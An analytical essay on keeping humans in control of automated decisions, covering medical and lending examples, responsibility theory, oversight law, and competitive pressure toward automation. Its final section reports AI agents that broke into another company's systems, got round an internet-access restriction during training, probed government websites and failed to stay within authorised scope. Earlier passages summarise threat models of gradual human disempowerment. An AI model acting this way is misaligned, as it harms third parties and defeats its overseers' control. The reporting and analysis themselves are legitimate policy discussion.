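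A trial run can reveal problems that did not appear in earlier data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold. A lender or hospital would also have to repeat such tests after approving a system, because conditions change. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which a software upgrade to X-ray machines changed an AI's performance.

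Small trials can't reveal faults that appear only at scale, like the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. They also provide little evidence about rare disasters. The lender should therefore be able to withdraw permission quickly, and should keep enough trained officers to take over.

Organisations can also design actions that people can undo. The lender could offer a credit line that starts at $1,000 instead of paying out $10,000 at once. If an audit found a fault in the model, the lender could freeze the unused credit. This helps only if people find the fault before the borrower has used the credit.

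One of the two possible decisions in a case may also be easier to reverse than the other. If AI wrongly recalls a woman after a mammogram, she faces worry and more tests, but a doctor can correct the mistake before any treatment. If AI wrongly clears her, nobody may look again until she has symptoms or returns for her next screening. The Spanish trial automated the decision to clear women, which saves the most reading because most scans are normal. Warren and colleagues mention the alternative of recalling women automatically when the AI is very confident they have cancer. That would save much less reading, but a person would still examine every woman affected by the AI's decision.

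## What is lost with human control even if decisions improve?

Suppose the lender combines selective review, audits and hard limits so well that it makes fewer mistakes than when officers decided every application. A woman whom the model refuses could still reasonably want to know who is responsible and how she can challenge the refusal, even if the model were more accurate than any officer. If most lenders use similar models, she could also reasonably want voters to have a say in how the models work.

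### Someone to answer for the decision

An automated system may cause harm that nobody involved chose or could have prevented. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It became a prominent worry in debates about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed account of what the phrase meant.

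In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control. Somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to make a decision. A person with real influence may still misunderstand what the system can do, or be unable to react in time. Criminal law also usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so courts would struggle to convict a nominal supervisor who had none of these, and a conviction would be unfair.

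Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt to automated systems a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. The adapted version has two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, it must always be possible to trace the results to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and why others might hold them responsible for it.

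Suppose a lender's managers think it is wrong to refuse applicants because of where they live, but the model does so indirectly by using data on where applicants shop. The model fails the tracking condition even if an officer approves every refusal. If that officer is the only person answerable for the refusals and doesn't know how the score works, the arrangement also fails the tracing condition. A fully automated model could meet both conditions if it used only facts the managers would defend and one of the managers understood its limits and answered for its results.

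These conditions are necessary, but a system that meets them could still be out of control. The tracking condition is also hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. Shareholders, borrowers and regulators want different things from a lending model, and the condition doesn't determine whose reasons should count most.

### The moral crumple zone

Even when a harm has a traceable cause, the blame can fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After the crash of Air France 447, one of her cases, public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

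In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at her phone.

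Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and the safety board criticised the company for doing too little about that. Uber also reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, so the operator did not bear all the consequences.

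An organisation can therefore have someone to blame even when no one is in control. The lender would be in this position if it gave an officer 15 seconds to review each application and disciplined her for every bad loan.

### A chance to contest the decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Taylor needed someone with the time and authority to listen to her, but that person didn't have to make the original decision.

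Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern systems as a whole. Such a right can be much cheaper than keeping a human in the loop. If the lender refuses 4,000 applicants a month and 5 per cent of them object, hearing those 200 cases for an hour each at $60 an hour would cost $12,000 a month. In the lender's original figures, having an officer approve every application cost an extra $280,000.

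The cheaper arrangement relies on applicants to notice mistakes. An applicant who doesn't know the model mixed up her file with a stranger's has no reason to object, and someone with two jobs may not have time. The lender would still need audits to find mistakes that nobody contests.

Research on human oversight has mostly focused on the operator. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that it should pay more attention to the person the decision affects. Computer scientists have developed methods for telling a refused applicant what would change the result, such as paying off $2,000 of debt. Ji considers this a major advance but points out that these methods take the system's target as given. The applicant learns how to meet the lender's definition of a good borrower but gets no chance to argue that the definition is wrong.

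### Is there a right to a human decision?

A general right to have a person decide would go much further than a right to object. Huq points out that engineers design and train every model, so a right to some human involvement would always be met. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person exercises judgement after the machine has classified the individual. He finds no reason that applies generally for this timing to matter so much.

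Accuracy can't justify a general right to a human decision, because machines often make fewer errors than people on high-volume predictions such as bail or eligibility for benefits. Some lawyers object that using a model means judging people by statistics about others instead of by evidence about them. Huq replies that human decision-makers often do the same. He finds people's interest in taking part and giving their own reasons a more plausible basis for the right, but still not enough.

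He thinks machines are currently unsuitable for decisions with a moral component, including many that courts make at trial, and for decisions where there is too little data or nothing sensible to predict. Elsewhere he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to mean that the tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. The right would therefore protect people only as well as those standards do.

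The interests of people harmed by worse decisions also count. In 2018, under pressure from residents, officials in Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that had been very good at predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes. They went back to choosing the dig sites themselves, and a much smaller share of their digs found such pipes. Each wasted dig presumably delayed the repair of a dangerous pipe elsewhere. If Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations of bail are even roughly right, insisting on judges' unaided decisions keeps thousands of people in jail who could safely go home.

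These people are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which defendants the model would have freed or which families would have had their pipes replaced sooner, but the harm to them is just as great. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes Huq's argument to support a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests the public may one day demand that governments use AI.

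In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that machines should not replace people just because people decide badly, since decisions about human beings involve emotional and moral considerations that this comparison leaves out. That is a good reason to be careful about what counts as a better decision, especially in sentencing or child custody. The argument is much less persuasive for decisions about lead water pipes, where there is a correct answer and a wrong one can leave someone with lead in their drinking water.

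### Self-government

Requiring officials to make each decision also limits what a government can do. Huq notes that relying entirely on machines makes each use of state power cheaper, so the state is likely to use it more. His example is armed drones, where keeping a person involved might prevent a rapid increase in their use. Similarly, a tax office that needs an inspector for every investigation can investigate only so many people. A government that relies on clerks, police and soldiers also needs their cooperation, which they sometimes refuse.

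People can also keep the meaning of a rule open. An official can notice that a rule written ten years ago no longer makes sense, whereas a model needs a fully specified objective. Huq accepts that these benefits may be real but doubts that an individual right is the way to secure them, because it depends on scattered people choosing to use it against far more powerful organisations. Courts, legislatures and audits might do better. His objection to the individual right succeeds, but it leaves open whether those institutions would keep control if software replaced most of the staff who carry out their decisions.

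### What the law asks for

Three recent laws require some human role, and all of them could apply to an organisation like the lender.

| Law | Decisions covered | The person's role | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | To intervene on request, where the law permits automation | May 2018 |
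| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses, including credit assessment and employment | To monitor the system, with the ability to override and stop it | December 2027 for most such uses |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | To corroborate a decision that relies primarily on an automated system | July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions unless they consent, the law authorises the decision, or it is necessary for a contract. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the organisation must still let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule merely by having an officer sign off on decisions based on the score.

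The word "solely" still leaves much room for argument. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that the law in effect requires a human in the loop but doesn't explain how to judge the quality of that person's review. Official guidelines call for "meaningful" review but, as Huq observes, don't define it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has achieved none of its purposes, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He recommends that the law protect people's agency by means beyond a human in the loop.

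Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to stop them. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed it. The new date for uses such as employment and credit assessment is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review, a legal news site. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

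California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the United States. If an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker that it used the system. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer finds from the file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's result.

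That is a sensible check because the reviewer looks at something the software didn't. But the law also lets the reviewer rely on the data the software used, and someone who rereads the same timecards may only repeat the software's mistake. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), although workers also have other remedies. The law doesn't cover hiring, but a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have.

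### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the public policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies ask of them, for reasons covered earlier, and that promising it makes it easier for governments to adopt tools they would otherwise have had to reject. An agency can answer complaints about a biased or inaccurate tool by saying that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official if something goes wrong.

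*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to companies that advertise a human in the loop to make a product sound safe, much as some firms exaggerate their environmental record. The paper also identifies a legal incentive for this practice. A proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, so a firm could have reduced its liability by adding a nominal reviewer.

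Green's point about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how many bad tools governments adopted because an oversight rule reassured them. Some agencies would have bought the same tools without a rule. The health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied fits his description fairly well, since doctors reviewed most enrolments and barely changed the result.

His remedy is to require agencies to justify using an algorithm for a given decision, show evidence that their staff can oversee it as planned, and then submit the plan to public review, all before they use the algorithm. This would stop agencies from promising oversight that nobody checks. It would also be slow, so if the existing human process is bad, people would have to live with it for longer.

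Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, catching individual errors, and achieving synergy with the AI. An organisation should know which of these it expects from its overseers, because each takes different skills. It should also formally assign people to the job, train them, and give them enough time. They also provide a template for documenting this. The template can't prove that oversight works, but an auditor could use it to notice, for example, that nobody has the authority to stop the system.

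The lender could directly test whether officers reduce mistakes by sending them a random sample of refusals, letting the model decide another sample alone, and comparing the mistakes in each. If the officers made no difference, the lender could stop calling them a safeguard and spend the money for their reviews on hearing appeals instead.

### How competition could remove people

So far, organisations and legislatures have chosen how much human control to keep. Some researchers argue that competition could take this choice away, because each firm or state would gain by removing people who slow it down, even if the combined result were one that none of them wanted.

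Suppose ten lenders compete, and each would gain $5 million a year by removing its officers. Each removal also raises the expected cost of a banking crisis by $20 million a year, which the ten lenders share equally. A lender that removes its officers gains $5 million and bears only $2 million of the harm, so it comes out $3 million ahead whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each gains $5 million and loses $20 million. With *N* firms, a private gain of *g* and a total harm of *c* from each removal, this trap exists whenever

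*c*/*N* < *g* < *c*.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a possible future in which AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, such as profits or reported crime, but helps less with goals they can't. Institutions gradually come to pursue the measures themselves, and people understand too little of what is happening to correct them. Many people would be better off for a while, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

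*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which companies automate their management one after another. The automated companies negotiate and produce faster, so they do more and more of their business with each other. Eventually people can no longer follow or stop what the companies do, and the companies use up resources that people need to survive. Critch stresses that no single system has to cause this, because if one company refused to take part, another would take its place.

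*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if elections and property rights remained in place. These changes could also reinforce one another, for example if automated companies used their wealth to lobby for weaker rules.

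The argument depends on four assumptions: removing people benefits the organisation that does it, most of the harm falls on others or comes later, nobody can enforce an agreement, and organisations find it hard to put people back. The evidence for the first is mixed, since automation clearly benefits organisations for some tasks but not yet for others. Critics have mostly challenged the other three.

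Regulation can remove the advantage of going first. Airlines can't compete by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, because regulators require two. In the example, all ten lenders would be better off under a rule that made them keep their officers, so they might even ask for such a rule. Regulation works less well between countries, which have no common regulator and may fear that a rival will gain a military advantage.

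Liability can make a firm bear the harm it causes others. If courts made each lender pay the full $20 million, it would lose $15 million by removing its officers. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American courts and legislatures could move in this direction with stricter liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. But a firm can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so liability deters the worst disasters least. It also works badly when thousands of firms each contribute a little to the harm.

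Customers may prefer a company that keeps people involved. In the example, a lender would keep its officers if removing them drove away customers worth more than $3 million a year. Huq mentions a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. That isn't the same as preferring a doctor to AI, and people don't always pay for what they say they want in surveys. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies have a commercial reason to keep control, because poorly controlled AI is likely to make too many errors to be worth using. Cruise's loss of its permits fits their view, but their argument is less reassuring about harms that build up slowly or that customers never see.

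Christiano disagreed with part of Critch's account and put more of the blame on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. If each owner had a system that served their interests, he argued, it could warn them where competition was leading and help them negotiate a way out. That seems partly right, but the lenders in the example already understand their situation perfectly and still need somebody to enforce a deal.

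### The AI laboratories in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI are a useful test of these arguments, because their leaders know the arguments well and compete intensely. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is a very clear example of the argument, since the company made its willingness to stop depend on its rivals.

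The companies have also given AI a larger share of their own work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Even so, a change this fast is what we would expect if the argument is right.

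OpenAI's behaviour that summer fits this account less well. After its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, six months after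 dropping its pledge.

These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. The shelved release is the best evidence, because OpenAI gave up revenue while its rivals were launching new models. But that claim is about harm that falls mainly on others, and these incidents also hurt OpenAI through bad publicity and a Senate investigation. A model that ignores its limits is also hard to sell. The first pause was short, too. Within a week of restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk.

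On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Ten days later Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

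Amodei's essay can support either side. He asked for coordination, and the only step his company took alone was the one that required the least sacrifice. The lenders in the example would behave the same way. But the leaders of two rival companies publicly agreed that they should slow down, which does not happen in Critch's story. Their agreement may also be partly self-interested, since a slower race would suit companies already ahead.

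At the end of September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it doesn't change what any of them would gain by breaking it. OpenAI has said it will resume the paused training only when it is confident in its additional safeguards. How long it waits while its competitors keep releasing models will be better evidence than anything the companies have signed.
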